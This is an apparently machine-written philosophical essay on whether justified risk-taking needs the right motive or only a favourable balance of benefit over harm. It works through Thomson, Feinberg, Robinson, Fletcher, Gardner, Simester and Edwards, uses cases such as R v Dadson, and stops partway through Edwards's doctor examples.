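# Does Justified Risk-Taking Require the Right Reasons, or Only a Favourable Balance of Benefit over Risk?

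## What does it mean to ask whether a risky act was justified?

In moral philosophy and criminal law, to justify an act is to show that it was all right to do even though something serious counted against it. The question arises mostly for acts that hurt people, damage their property or put them in danger, such as a risky operation, a swerve into the next lane or the release of a hazardous product. Nearly everyone accepts that some such acts are justified, but people disagree about what justifies them. One camp considers only whether the good that the act does, or could be expected to do, outweighs the harm. The other also considers why the person did it, so two people could do the same thing with the same results and only one be justified.

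In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, Joel Feinberg (1977) describes a hiker caught in an unexpected blizzard high in the mountains. The hiker finds an empty cabin, locked and boarded up for the winter, smashes a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the owner's furniture to keep warm. Hardly anyone thinks the hiker should have frozen to death outside, yet the owner had never agreed to any of this.

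### Infringing a right and violating it

Feinberg describes the case in terms that Judith Jarvis Thomson had introduced a year earlier in *Self-Defense and Rights* (1976). If a man has a right not to be punched in the nose, anyone who punches him there *infringes* that right, and also *violates* it if the punch is wrongful. An infringement with a good enough justification is therefore not a violation. In these terms, the hiker infringed the owner's property rights but did not violate them.

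Thomson argues that the cabin owner still had a right once the blizzard struck because someone has to pay for the damage. In her example, a child will die without protein, and the only way to get some in time is to break into an absent neighbour's locked freezer and take a steak. Most people would say to go ahead. But the rescuer has to pay for the freezer and the steak afterwards, and Thomson thinks this shows conclusively that the neighbour had a right against the break-in. If the neighbour had only a right against *wrongful* break-ins, the rescuer would not have done anything the neighbour had a right against, and would owe nothing. Feinberg makes the same argument about the cabin. He thinks that compensating the owner is like repaying a debt, and quite different from giving charity to someone who has had bad luck.

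A well-known American case had the same result. In November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm began. By the time the crew finished unloading, the wind had reached 50 miles an hour and they could not get a tug. They kept the ship tied up, replacing lines as they broke or chafed, while the waves threw it against the dock and caused $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), Justice O'Brien, writing for the majority of the Minnesota Supreme Court, found that the crew had shown good judgement and that casting off would have been highly imprudent. He still held the shipowner liable because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock. He wrote that the owner would have owed nothing if the lines had broken without anyone's negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock. Two judges dissented,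 arguing that the damage was an inevitable accident and that a dock owner who contracts to moor ships takes that risk.

Russ Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, doubts that a debt of this kind proves that anyone infringed a right. He thinks rights have built-in exceptions, so the cabin owner never had a right against freezing hikers. He points out that a driver who fills up at a petrol station owes the station money but has infringed no right. And a rescuer who crosses a stranger's lawn to reach a child drowning next door surely owes nothing, even though on Thomson's account the rescuer has infringed the stranger's property right. Thomson had objected to built-in exceptions because one must first work out whether the break-in is permissible and then write the exception to fit, so the right explains nothing. Shafer-Landau replies that her theory requires the same work, since she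 too has to decide which infringements are justified.

His examples do seem to show that we can't infer directly from a duty to pay that a right was infringed. Thomson had loosened that inference herself in *Some Ruminations on Rights*, a year after the freezer case. She suggested that people who take a stranger's medicine to save a child may owe the stranger only part of the cost, enough that the stranger bears no more of the burden than they do. That reasoning does not carry over easily to the *Reynolds*, whose owner was saving its own property and had no obvious claim on anyone to share the bill. But what justifies an act does not depend on how this argument is settled. Shafer-Landau agrees that the hiker may break in and that considerations on the owner's side can keep some moral weight afterwards. The language of infringement is a convenient way to acknowledge that weight.

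### Justified, permissible, excused, blameless

An act is *permissible* if it is not wrong to do. Many permissible acts, such as burning one's own firewood, need no justification. The legal philosopher John Gardner argues in *Justifications and Reasons* that, in the strict sense, people need a justification only when there is some reason against what they do, and that they have a complete one when the reasons in favour are strong enough to prevail. The reasons against are then, in his terms, defeated but not cancelled. They still count against the act, which is why someone can sensibly regret the harm done by an act that was right.

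An *excuse* is a ground for not blaming someone whose act was not justified. Thomson uses the medicine case to show the difference between excuse and justification. In one version, the drug is in a locked box on the porch of an owner who is out of town. Thomson denies that breaking the box open would be wrong but excusable, because it would not be true for a bystander to tell the rescuers that they ought not to go ahead. An excuse also needs some content, such as that the owner provoked the rescuers or that they were too frantic to think. The rescuers may be calm and have weighed everything with care, in which case they have no excuse, but they don't need one because they did nothing wrong.

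*Blameless* describes a person, not an act. An excuse can leave someone blameless for an act that was not justified. It is less obvious that everyone who does a justified thing is blameless, since people sometimes do the right thing in a contemptible spirit. One can say that such a person did a justified act but is blameworthy for the spirit in which he did it, or that the act was not justified when he did it. Much of the dispute is over which description is correct.

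### The reasons there are and the reasons people act on

The word "reason" has two senses here. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts for or against an act, whether or not anybody notices it. A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which a person acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it. If ministers bring in the tax because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, that normative reason still exists, but it is not their motivating reason, or is only part of it. Gardner calls the two kinds "guiding" and "explanatory" reasons.

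A person can also have a motivating reason without a normative one. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful, but she has not been, so he has no normative reason to kill her.

Intention, motive and belief are also distinct. A person's *intention* is what he sets out to do, whether as an end or as a means to it. His *motive* is what makes him want to do it, and is close to his motivating reason. His *beliefs* are what he takes to be true. The hiker believes that the storm is deadly, he intends to break the window and get warm, and his motive is to stay alive. A neighbour with an old grudge against the cabin's owner might be caught in the same storm and also know that he will die if he stays outside. But he smashes the window and burns the chairs purely out of spite, and the storm plays no part in his decision. He has the same beliefs as the hiker and does the same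 damage. As Gardner observes, believing in a fact that would support an act is not the same as acting because of it.

The two main positions disagree about this neighbour. The *balance view* holds that an act is justified if the reasons or expected benefits in its favour outweigh the reasons or risks against it, whatever the person's motive. The *reasons view* holds that an act is justified only if the balance is favourable and the person acted for the right kind of reason.

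The neighbour was therefore justified on the balance view but not on the reasons view. Criminal lawyers call their version of the balance view the deeds theory. They argue mostly about a more extreme case, in which the person does not even know of the facts that support what he does.

The reasons view requires more than good intentions. Gardner, who holds a version of it, says that there must really have been a normative reason for the act and that the person must have acted on it. Othello fails the first requirement, however sincere he is. The balance view can also consider more than the number of people harmed. Thomson imagines a villain who will kill five people unless someone else kills a man called Charles. Five deaths are worse than one, and killing Charles would also mean fewer infringed rights, but she thinks it is clear that nobody may kill him. Supporters of the balance view can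 agree if they give the reasons against killing Charles more weight than they would by counting alone.

### Judged by the facts, the evidence or the belief

Suppose that the blizzard, against every sign, would have ended ten minutes after the hiker reached the cabin. Whether the break-in was justified depends on whether we judge it by the facts, the available evidence or the hiker's beliefs. Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* gives these options their standard labels, which *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out and criticises. An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong supposing that what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe were true. It is wrong in the *belief-relative*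 sense if it would be wrong supposing that the person's own beliefs about the facts were true.

With the freak change of weather, the break-in was justified relative to the evidence but not the facts. If instead the sky had been clear and the forecast good, and the hiker had broken in because of a dream about snow, the break-in would have been justified only relative to the hiker's beliefs.

The magazine's own example is the reverse case. Someone snatches a sweet from a baby and throws it in the dirt for fun, but the sweet contains a deadly poison. Given the facts, this saves a life, but given what the person believes, it is just a mean theft. If the wrapper carried a warning that the person saw but failed to take in, the evidence also supported taking the sweet away. "Evidence" is also ambiguous, since more evidence may exist than the person has.

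Some philosophers deny that these are just three ways of talking, each fine for its purpose. Suppose a host serves a cake without knowing that someone has poisoned it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "perspectivists" think the host may have been justified, because a person's reasons depend on what he is in a position to know. "Objectivists" answer that the host may have acted rationally, but that only the facts determine whether serving the cake was justified.

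This dispute is separate from the one between the balance view and the reasons view, though the two are easy to confuse. The spiteful neighbour's beliefs, for example, were all true and well supported, so the verdict on his act is the same whether we judge it by the facts, the evidence or his beliefs. If something was missing, it was in his reasons for acting.

The phrase "justified by its outcomes" has the same ambiguity. It can refer to actual results, which nobody knows until afterwards, or to expected results, which are the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. A gamble with a one in ten chance of killing 5,000 people and a nine in ten chance of killing nobody has an expected death toll of 500, although it will never kill exactly 500.

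### Five developers

The following example, with invented figures, keeps the act the same and varies the reasons, the evidence and the luck. Five companies each release the same kind of artificial intelligence model to the public. On the best available evidence, each release has an expected benefit of 5,000 lives saved, for example through better medical care, and an expected harm of 500 lives lost through misuse or malfunction.

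| Developer | What it does about the evidence | Why it releases | How things turn out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Checks it carefully | For the benefits | Favourably |
| B | Checks it carefully | Only for revenue | Favourably |
| C | Never looks | For revenue | Favourably |
| D | Checks it carefully | For the benefits | Unfavourably |
| E | Relies on a flattering estimate that no careful reader would accept | For the benefits | Favourably |

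B would have gone ahead with its release whatever the check had shown. The people who run B know that the balance is favourable, as A's do, but this knowledge did not influence their decision. In that respect B is like the neighbour at the cabin window. The best evidence supports C's release just as strongly as A's, but nobody at C has read it, so they do not know that the balance is favourable.

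D could do exactly as A does and still have it end badly. Suppose that each model has an even chance of saving 9,000 lives or 1,000, an average of 5,000, and separately a one in ten chance of causing 5,000 deaths, an average of 500. Such a release saves more people than it kills nineteen times in twenty. D's release is the one time in twenty that it doesn't, saving 1,000 people and killing 5,000. A knew nothing more than D that could have warned D of this.

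E wants the right thing, and its conclusion that the benefits outweigh the harms happens to be true. The best evidence would have supported that conclusion, but E based it on an estimate too poor to support any conclusion. Whether E acted for a good reason therefore depends on whether its reason was the actual benefits or the benefits as the estimate described them.

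## Is an act justified if the person doing it does not know what justifies it?

The spiteful neighbour at the cabin window at least knew about the storm. In real cases, people rarely know nothing of the facts that support what they do. Westen (2018), in *Unwitting Justification*, doubts that anyone in the field could document such a case, except perhaps an English one from 1850. Lawyers still disagree about whether the court decided that case correctly.

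### The constable who shot a thief

In *R v Dadson*, Dadson, a constable, was watching a copse from which people had been stealing wood. He carried a loaded gun. Waters came out of the copse with stolen wood, ignored Dadson's calls to stop and ran. Dadson had no other way of stopping him, so he shot him in the leg. A jury convicted Dadson of unlawfully shooting at Waters with intent to cause grievous bodily harm.

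Smith (1989) explains in *Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law* that the court assumed anyone making an arrest could lawfully wound an escaping felon. But stealing growing wood was usually a petty offence, with a fine of £5 and no power of arrest. It became a felony only if the thief already had two convictions for it. Waters had been convicted repeatedly, so he was a felon, but Dadson did not know this. The trial judge, Erle J, told the jury that a felony Dadson knew nothing about could not justify the shot. The judges who reviewed the case agreed.

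Gardner finds two conditions in this ruling: Waters had to be a felon, and Dadson had to know or believe that he was. The second condition was not met, which was enough to decide the case, so the ruling doesn't establish whether knowledge would have been sufficient. For example, it leaves open whether a constable would be justified if he knew that a man was a felon but shot him over a gambling debt.

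The English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams argued for many years that the decision was wrong. If it were right, he said, a British soldier who killed an enemy in battle, thinking he was killing his own drill-sergeant, would be guilty of murder, which Williams thought preposterous. Smith agrees that this would be preposterous but thinks the cases differ. Murder is by definition the killing of someone "under the Queen's peace", which does not cover an enemy soldier at war with the Queen. The British soldier needs no defence because part of the offence is missing. In Dadson's case, no part of the offence was missing unless the shooting was lawful, which was the point in dispute.

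Smith thinks logic does not settle the matter and the law must choose a policy. He favours convicting Dadson, because it was pure chance that Waters had a criminal record and Dadson's conduct was no better for it. This is a good argument for punishing Dadson for something. It is less clear that Dadson should get the same punishment as a constable who shot a petty thief, since he stopped a man whom the law allowed him to stop by force.

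### The soldier who was not making an arrest

A person can know the facts that might justify an act without acting because of them, as in the Northern Irish case *R v Thain* (1985). Private Thain chased and shot dead an unarmed young man called Reilly, who had assaulted another member of Thain's patrol. Thain said that Reilly had looked back as he ran and seemed to be reaching for a pistol, but neither the trial judge nor the Court of Appeal believed that Thain had expected to be shot at. His counsel also appears to have argued, relying on a passage in Williams's textbook, that the shot was reasonable as a way of arresting Reilly, whatever Thain had in mind.

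Smith supposes, for the sake of argument, that Reilly had helped to shoot or stab a soldier, which he had not, and that the law would have allowed deadly force to arrest him for it. He thinks Thain would still have had no defence. Thain had said that he had decided to let Reilly get away if Reilly did not stop. The Court of Appeal held that a man who has decided against firing to make an arrest cannot claim that he used force "in effecting an arrest".

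Thain lost because he did not fire in order to arrest anyone, so he could have known every fact that supported an arrest and still have lost. He is in the same position as the spiteful neighbour, and as developer B, which releases only for revenue. But *Thain* is weaker support for the reasons view than it looks, because the defence covered force used in making an arrest, and those words already describe a purpose. A defence with different wording might not require one.

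### Robinson's deeds theory

Paul Robinson, an American professor of criminal law, is the best-known defender of the opposite position. Robinson (1975), in *A Theory of Justification*, argues from the purpose of criminal law. If its purpose is retribution, there must be some harm to punish, so the criminal law should not concern itself with an act that turns out to be beneficial or harmless.

A justified act usually does some harm, such as a wound in the leg. Robinson (1996), in *Competing Theories of Justification*, says that this harm is outweighed because the act avoids a greater harm or achieves a greater good. He calls this a "deeds" theory, as opposed to a "reasons" theory. A later chapter, *Testing Competing Theories*, describes justified conduct as conduct that we would happily tolerate if the same circumstances arose again. If the law's purpose is to have escaping felons stopped,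 we should be content for another constable to stop the next one. That constable need not be ignorant of the justification, as Dadson was.

The theory also depends on distinguishing rules about what citizens may do, such as "You may use force against an attacker", from rules about whom judges and juries should punish, such as "Do not punish someone who reasonably but wrongly thought he was under attack". Robinson thinks that if a court calls both real and mistaken self-defence "justified", the public cannot tell from the verdict whether the act was permitted. He would call only permitted acts justified and would excuse the mistaken person.

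Dadson thought he had no right to shoot the man, so even on the deeds theory a court can convict him of an *attempt*, meaning that he tried to commit a crime and did not succeed.

The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, whose criticisms Westen sets out to answer, objects that a justification based on the facts alone cannot guide anyone's actions. People do have to rely on their own beliefs to apply such a rule, but the same is true of most rules. A 30-mile-an-hour speed limit applies to the car's actual speed, even though the driver has to rely on the speedometer.

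Gardner objects to Robinson's 1975 claim that the law encourages justified behaviour as well as tolerating it. He argues that this treats the reasons against the act as cancelled when they are only defeated, and points out that Robinson later described justified conduct as causing a harm that the law recognises. His objection seems right, but the deeds theory can do without the claim about encouragement, because it requires only that the law would tolerate the same act again.

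Robinson also appeals to what ordinary people think. *Testing Competing Theories* includes a study in which community views matched the deeds theory better than the reasons theory. Robinson thinks a match with shared intuitions counts in a theory's favour. The result matters if the law should follow public opinion on such questions, but it does not show whether the public is right.

### Fletcher's reply

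George Fletcher, another American criminal lawyer, answered Robinson in a 1975 article, *The Right Deed for the Wrong Reason*, and sets out his own view at more length in an encyclopaedia entry, *Justification*. Someone who kills in justified self-defence breaks the general rule against killing, but exercises a privilege to do so. On Fletcher's view, people earn that privilege by acting on the ground for which it exists.

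Fletcher's example is a physician who is about to murder a patient by injecting air into his veins. The patient, unaware of this, hits the physician, perhaps because he is angry about the fee. Fletcher says the assault is unjustified, though it would have been justified if the patient had known what the physician was about to do. In his view, a justification is a good reason for breaking a rule, and the patient did not have that reason because he could not act on something he did not know.

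The example depends on the two senses of "reason" that Gardner separates. The murder plot was a very strong normative reason to hit the physician. It was not the patient's motivating reason, but Robinson can accept that and still ask why it matters.

Fletcher answers that a justification works differently from the definition of a crime. Someone who shoots a corpse has not committed homicide, even if he believed it was a living man, because he has killed nobody. But someone who kills an attacker without knowing about the attack has still killed a human being. Fletcher thinks our regret at the death shows that a real prohibition was broken, and that a lucky coincidence is not enough to make the killing lawful. This explains how the law could treat the two cases differently, but I doubt it shows that the law must. Robinson can reply that the life saved makes up for the death, and that this life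 is saved whether or not the killer knew about the attack.

Two of Smith's examples, both involving excuses, suggest that the answer may vary from one defence to another. In one, a man with a grudge is about to throw a brick through Fred's window. Someone behind him threatens to shoot him unless he throws it, but he does not hear the threat and throws the brick out of spite. He cannot plead duress, because that defence exists for people whose will gives way to a threat. In the other, a nine-year-old stabs someone, believing himself to be ten, which was then the age of criminal responsibility. He still has a defence, because the law exempted children under ten from conviction, whatever they believed about their age.

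### Two test cases

Steinhoff gives an example, which Westen also uses, of a woman called Jill who has always wanted to murder Earl because she does not like his nose. She sees him in a restaurant and shoots him dead. She does not know that Earl was about to murder a business rival there, or that shooting him was the only way to prevent it.

In a real case of the opposite kind, two English police officers shot and gravely injured Stephen Waldorf in the street in the early 1980s. They mistook him for an escaped criminal who was armed and dangerous. Waldorf closely resembled the man and was in a car with the man's girlfriend, but he was innocent and unarmed. Smith reports that the officers said they had fired because they thought he was about to shoot them. The prosecution accepted that they had made a genuine mistake, and the jury acquitted them. The comparison with Jill assumes that the mistake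 was also reasonable.

Lawyers have traditionally tied what other people may do about an act to whether it is justified or merely excused. On this theory, others may help with a justified act, and its target may not resist. If the act is merely excused, its target may resist and others may not help. The table applies these rules to both cases. It shows Fletcher's view, which requires both the justifying facts and the right reason, separately from a simpler view on which a reasonable belief is enough. Robinson uses his arguments about mistakes against the simpler view.

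| Question | Deeds theory | Reasonable belief is enough | Fletcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is Jill guilty of? | Attempted murder | Murder | Murder |
| May others help Jill? | Yes | No | No |
| May Earl resist Jill? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Are the officers guilty? | No, they have an excuse | No, they were justified | No, they have an excuse |
| May others help the officers? | No | Yes | No |
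| May Waldorf resist? | Yes | No | Yes |

Fletcher and Robinson agree about the officers. Fletcher writes that a belief, even a reasonable one, cannot by itself create a right to injure an innocent person. He and Robinson disagree only about Jill.

The deeds theory gives a better answer to whether Earl may resist. It would be strange if Earl, seconds away from murdering someone, could lawfully shoot Jill because she had the wrong motive. It would be stranger still if a bystander who knew everything could lawfully stop her and so let the rival die. A supporter of Fletcher could say that Earl has lost his right of self-defence by attacking someone else. But that explanation, like Robinson's, depends on what Earl is doing and not on Jill's state of mind. The bystander would also be justified in shooting Earl to protect the rival.

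The deeds theory also has a result that many people would find hard to accept. Westen imagines two old enemies who meet by chance and draw their guns at the same instant, each meaning to murder the other. One fires slightly sooner and kills the other, who was about to fire. Westen argues that because each man threatened the other in exactly the same way, the law cannot treat only one of them as the wrongful attacker. He concludes that whichever man survives is guilty of attempted murder, but not murder.

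Smith's discussion of Waldorf raises a problem for the view that a reasonable belief is enough. He imagines armed police on a moor mistaking an innocent grouse shooter for a dangerous criminal. If the man takes the officers for armed thugs and fires first, neither he nor they have committed a crime. The problem arises if he has heard about the search on his radio and realises what is happening. The Northern Irish Court of Appeal suggested in *Browne* (1973), without having to decide the point, that the law protects officers in this position even if they are wrong about the facts. Smith thinks the man should have a defence if he fires because it is the only way to save his life, since denying him one would require an innocent man to let himself be shot.

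However, Smith would give the man a defence even if the officers were justified, because what matters is what we can reasonably expect of him. Similarly, he says that if a passer-by had helped the officers who shot Waldorf, it would be outrageous to convict him on the ground that they were only excused, and that the passer-by's liability should depend on the facts as he believed them to be. If Smith is right, we can infer less about everyone else's rights from the label on one person's act than the table suggests, and the case of Earl gives Robinson less support.

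### What legal systems require

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted for American states to adopt or adapt, defines most of its justifications by belief. Force in self-defence is justifiable when the person *believes* that it is immediately necessary to protect himself from unlawful force. Under this definition, the officers who shot Waldorf were justified, but Jill was not. Fletcher accused the drafters of pretending that the problem of mistake did not exist, and Robinson responded in *In Defense of the Model Penal Code*. Robinson's own theory also departs from the Code here, since he would not call the officers justified.

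English judges have moved in the same direction on self-defence. In *Williams (Gladstone)* (1983), the Court of Appeal held that a court must judge a defendant on the facts as he honestly believed them to be, even if the belief was unreasonable. In *Attorney-General for Northern Ireland's Reference (No. 1 of 1975)* (1976), the House of Lords had earlier considered a soldier who shot a fleeing suspect, honestly and reasonably but mistakenly believing him to be a terrorist. The judges treated the reasonableness of the force as a question of fact, not law.

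These cases concern people who believed in a danger that did not exist, so they do not directly settle what happens to someone who is unaware of a real one. Smith thinks the *Dadson* rule probably applies to self-defence as well. In his example, a practical joker points what looks like a toy pistol at a colleague and tells him he must die. The colleague loses his temper, throws a heavy inkstand and kills him. The pistol turns out to be real and loaded, and the joker has left a note saying he meant to kill. In Smith's view, the colleague could not plead self-defence.

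The law on arrest looked more favourable to Williams. A 1967 statute, and then the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 as it stood when Smith wrote, allowed anyone to arrest a person who was in fact guilty of a sufficiently serious offence, with no mention of suspicion. Williams took this as a victory. Smith replied that the arrester also had to tell the arrested person the ground for the arrest, and nobody can give a valid ground that he does not know. Otherwise, a man who arrested someone for calling him a liar would be justified if that person had committed bigamy five years before. On Smith's reading, the change protected people who acted on a correct hunch, and Dadson had no such hunch.

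In the 1980s, a team that included Smith drafted a criminal code for England and proposed dropping the *Dadson* rule for arrest, crime prevention and self-defence. The team mainly wanted consistency, because Parliament had already legislated on arrest and one incident can involve all three. Parliament never enacted the code.

German criminal lawyers generally require a subjective element of justification, meaning that the defender must at least know of the attack. But the prevailing academic view is that someone who lacks this knowledge is guilty only of an attempt. This view distinguishes wrongful conduct from a wrongful result. Jill's conduct was wrong because of what she set out to do, but the law allowed the result, and wrongful conduct without a wrongful result has the structure of an attempt. A minority of German writers would still convict her of the completed offence. German law also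 separates real from mistaken self-defence, as *Justification* notes with approval.

### Convicting of an attempt

Westen argues that Jill has committed attempted murder whichever theory a legal system adopts. Courts generally judge attempts on the facts as the defendant believed them to be, and Jill believed she was killing a man who threatened nobody. The two camps therefore agree that she should be punished, but disagree about whether it should be for the attempt alone or for murder, which in practice usually carries a heavier sentence.

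The philosopher Antony Duff has said that the debate seems "irresoluble". According to the abstract of *Unwitting Justification*, this is true only while commentators ignore why the law treats completed crimes more severely than failed ones. Westen takes his answer from Plato's *Laws*. A would-be murderer who misses deserves as much punishment as one who hits, but the community may impose less because it is relieved that nobody died. Westen thinks an informed community would also be relieved by Jill's shot, since it saved an innocent man. He thinks it would be relieved, too, if a man burned his neighbour's cornfield out of malice and unknowingly created a firebreak that saved the town.

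People are not always relieved when an act is justified, though. Westen describes five villagers who are about to die as a side effect of an air raid that will save a hundred civilians. The bomber has already killed some animals nearby, and the villagers shoot it down in anger, unaware that it is coming back to drop the bombs that would kill them. Westen is inclined to think they would have been permitted to defend themselves had they known. But the crew and the hundred civilians die, and nobody would be relieved about that. It is hard to see why the villagers should get the lighter sentence if it depends on relief, but perhaps they should if it depends on whether the facts permitted the act.

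Smith dislikes the compromise. He imagines a jury that has heard how a modern Dadson deliberately shot a man. The judge tells the jury to find Dadson not guilty of unlawfully shooting the man but guilty of attempting to do so. Smith asks how anyone can be justified in shooting at someone with intent to kill and also guilty of attempted murder. If policy requires a conviction, he thinks it should be for the completed crime.

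The verdict would sound strange, partly because the word "attempt" suggests that the shot missed. The shooter failed only in the attempt to shoot someone *unlawfully*. The verdict is consistent with Robinson's claim that no unjustified harm occurred. It also bases a conviction on what was in the shooter's mind, as Fletcher wants, although Fletcher would still object to calling the shooting itself lawful.

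The compromise works best for people who set out to do what they believe is wrong. Westen notes that most American jurisdictions limit attempt liability to people who act with purpose or knowledge. That covers Jill, but it would not cover developer C, which releases its model without looking at the evidence and has no wish to hurt anyone. Many of those jurisdictions have a separate offence of reckless endangerment, which can apply to a dangerous act even if it does no harm.

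## If reasons matter, which reasons are the correct ones?

Suppose Fletcher is right that Jill's shot was unjustified because she did not fire it to save Earl's intended victim. Now suppose she knows what Earl is about to do. She might shoot him to save the victim, or to stop him from barging into her on his way across the restaurant, or partly to save the victim and partly because she still dislikes his nose. Anyone who thinks that reasons matter has to say which of these reasons would justify the shot.

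Three legal philosophers who accept the reasons view have given increasingly strict answers. Gardner thinks one permitted reason in favour of the act is enough, even a trivial one, so long as the permitted reasons together are strong enough. Andrew Simester, of the National University of Singapore, requires a reason that is strong enough by itself. James Edwards, of Oxford, thinks the person must also have had good grounds for treating the reason as strong enough.

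### Gardner's argument

Gardner's argument relies on the idea of an *undefeated reason*, a permitted reason that, together with the other permitted reasons for the act, is at least as weighty as the reasons against it.

1. A justification defeats the reasons against an act without cancelling them, so the reasons on both sides still count.
2. Reasons can guide people only by motivating them. To do what the balance of reasons supports as reliably as possible, people should therefore always act for some undefeated reason.
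3. Someone who points to a good effect that did not move him has not shown that he met this requirement. He still has to name an undefeated reason for which he did act. Once he names one, it justifies the act, and the good effect adds nothing to his case.
4. Reasons against an act cannot be subject to the same requirement, because nobody can do something for a reason not to do it. They count whether or not the person gave them any thought.
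5. An unwanted side effect therefore counts against an act, but a good side effect does not count in its favour.

In Westen's example, an arsonist burns a neighbour's cornfield out of malice and unknowingly saves the town. Saving the town does not count in his favour because that was not why he lit the fire. But if the smoke had choked a passer-by, that would have counted against him even though he did not intend it.

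Some people would reject the argument at the start because they hold the "closure view", discussed in *In Defence of Defences*, that nothing is wrong unless it is wrong all things considered. On this view, a person with a good enough reason has done no wrong that needs justifying. Gardner accepts that a legal system could work like this by writing every exception into the definitions of its crimes. Defendants could then rely on facts they had ignored, as Smith's soldier can when he kills an enemy by mistake. Gardner thinks justification would not matter in such a system. He also thinks the system would work badly, because crimes have to be clearly defined in advance, and definitions that tried to cover every exception would be too rigid or too vague.

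Gardner admits there is no general test for whether an exception belongs to the definition of a crime or to the defences. Whether a defendant's motive matters in court may therefore depend on how the law happens to divide the two. His starting point is easier to defend outside the courts, where people do regret harm they were right to cause.

The harder question is why people must act for an undefeated reason. Gardner could have relied on the broadly Kantian idea that the point of a reason is for people to act on it. He rejects that idea because nobody can act on a reason against what he is doing, so on that view such reasons would have hardly any force of their own. He thinks reasons are there to guide what people do, not why they do it, and he calls this the grain of truth in Robinson's view. He instead gives an instrumental argument that people who act for undefeated reasons are more likely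 to do what they ought to do.

That is a good argument for a habit, but it less clearly shows that an act is unjustified when someone ignored the habit and still did the right thing. A proofreader who skips pages has a bad method, but the skipped pages may still contain no mistakes.

Gardner considers the objection that the law should aim only to prevent harm. He replies that even a law with this sole aim should take account of motives, because people who act in self-defence prevent harm more reliably than people who act in the same situations out of spite or fear of the legal consequences. Robinson could accept this and still favour convicting the spiteful person only of an attempt, since that conviction also gives people a reason not to act out of spite.

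### When a trivial reason is enough

Gardner's requirement is less demanding than it sounds. In a short restatement of his argument, he imagines deciding whether to mow the lawn or finish writing a paper. It is a nice day, the grass needs cutting, he could do with the exercise and somebody has asked him to mow. If these reasons together outweigh the case for staying in, all of them are undefeated. He is justified if he mows for any one of them, and he need not notice the others. But if he mows at daybreak to annoy neighbours who have done nothing to deserve it, he is not justified, because annoying them is not a reason to mow at all.

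Gardner also separates justified acts from *creditable* ones. Some critics think that motives matter only to whether a person deserves praise, and that escaping blame takes much less. Gardner agrees that escaping blame takes less. People deserve credit when they act for especially good reasons, such as supporting their friends out of affection or telling the truth because it is the truth. People who act with particular skill may deserve credit too. Someone who acts clumsily and for a banal reason deserves no credit but can still be justified.

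Without a further restriction, this would be much too lenient for serious wrongs. A hiker caught in Feinberg's blizzard might break into the cabin only because she would like to sleep in a proper bed. Comfort is a genuine reason for breaking in, and the reasons for breaking in outweigh the reasons against, because the storm would have killed her. Gardner answers that a prohibition both adds to the reasons against an act and rules out most of the reasons for doing it, however weighty they are. Philosophers call the reasons ruled out *excluded* reasons. The criminal law excludes nearly every reason for hurting people or taking their property, but readmits a few, such as self-defence, the prevention of crime and necessity. The hiker has to act for one of those, and wanting a proper bed is probably not among them.

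The test therefore depends heavily on which reasons are excluded, and we cannot find that out just by weighing the reasons for and against an act.

### A reason that is permitted but too weak

Simester objects in *Fundamentals of Criminal Law* that a reason can be permitted and still be far too weak. In his example, which Edwards calls Defender 2 in *Justification and Motivation* (2023, in print 2026), an attacker runs at a woman, meaning to push her aside and kill a bystander behind her. She does not know the bystander is there, and she kills the attacker to avoid being pushed.

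Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, gives the reasons numerical weights. The reason against killing the attacker weighs 99. Saving the bystander's life is a reason to kill him that weighs 100, and avoiding the push is another that weighs 1. Both are reasons for defensive force, so plausibly neither is excluded. Together they weigh 101, so both are undefeated. The woman acted to avoid the push, so she is justified under Gardner's test, even though as far as she knew that was the only reason to kill him.

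Her reason is undefeated only because of the bystander's life, yet on Gardner's argument that life adds nothing to her case, because it did not move her. Gardner answered a similar worry about the lawn by saying that people need not go through all the reasons before they act, because instinct often does better. This is a fair answer to the complaint that his test requires too much thought, but it does not help a woman who thinks that avoiding a shove is worth a life.

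Simester therefore requires a *sufficient reason*, a permitted reason that by itself weighs at least as much as the reasons against the act. Avoiding the push has a weight of 1 against 99, so the woman was not justified.

According to Edwards, Simester seems to apply this requirement only to wrongs that people commit intentionally. Someone who merely foresees that he will do the wrong need only be aware that a sufficient reason exists. Suppose a landowner opens a sluice gate to fill his trout pond. He knows that this will ruin someone else's garden and save a village from flooding, but he cares nothing about the village. Under the weaker requirement, he is justified in flooding the garden. The spiteful neighbour at the cabin breaks the window on purpose, so it is not enough for him to know about the storm.

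This difference makes some sense, because the landowner does not flood the garden to achieve anything, so it is odd to ask his reason for flooding it. But the weaker requirement gives up part of Gardner's asymmetry, since saving the village counts in the landowner's favour even though it did not motivate him.

### Edwards's third condition

Edwards agrees with Simester about Defender 2 but thinks Simester's test is also too lenient. He compares three doctors, each of whom operates because the patient will otherwise soon die.

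In Operation 1, the doctor properly checks whether the operation is the recommended treatment and whether the patient consents. She has adequate evidence of both, but the patient does not in fact consent. In Operation 2, the doctor thinks prolonging a patient's life is a good enough reason to operate with or without consent, so she does not check properly. The patient happens to consent, and the operation happens to work. In Operation 3, the doctor checks as carefully as in Operation 1, and the patient does consent.

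Operation 2 is the case that matters for Simester. Prolonging the patient's life is a weighty reason, and consent makes it a permitted one, so the doctor has acted for a sufficient reason. But she would also have operated on a patient who refused, and Edwards thinks she is plainly at fault.

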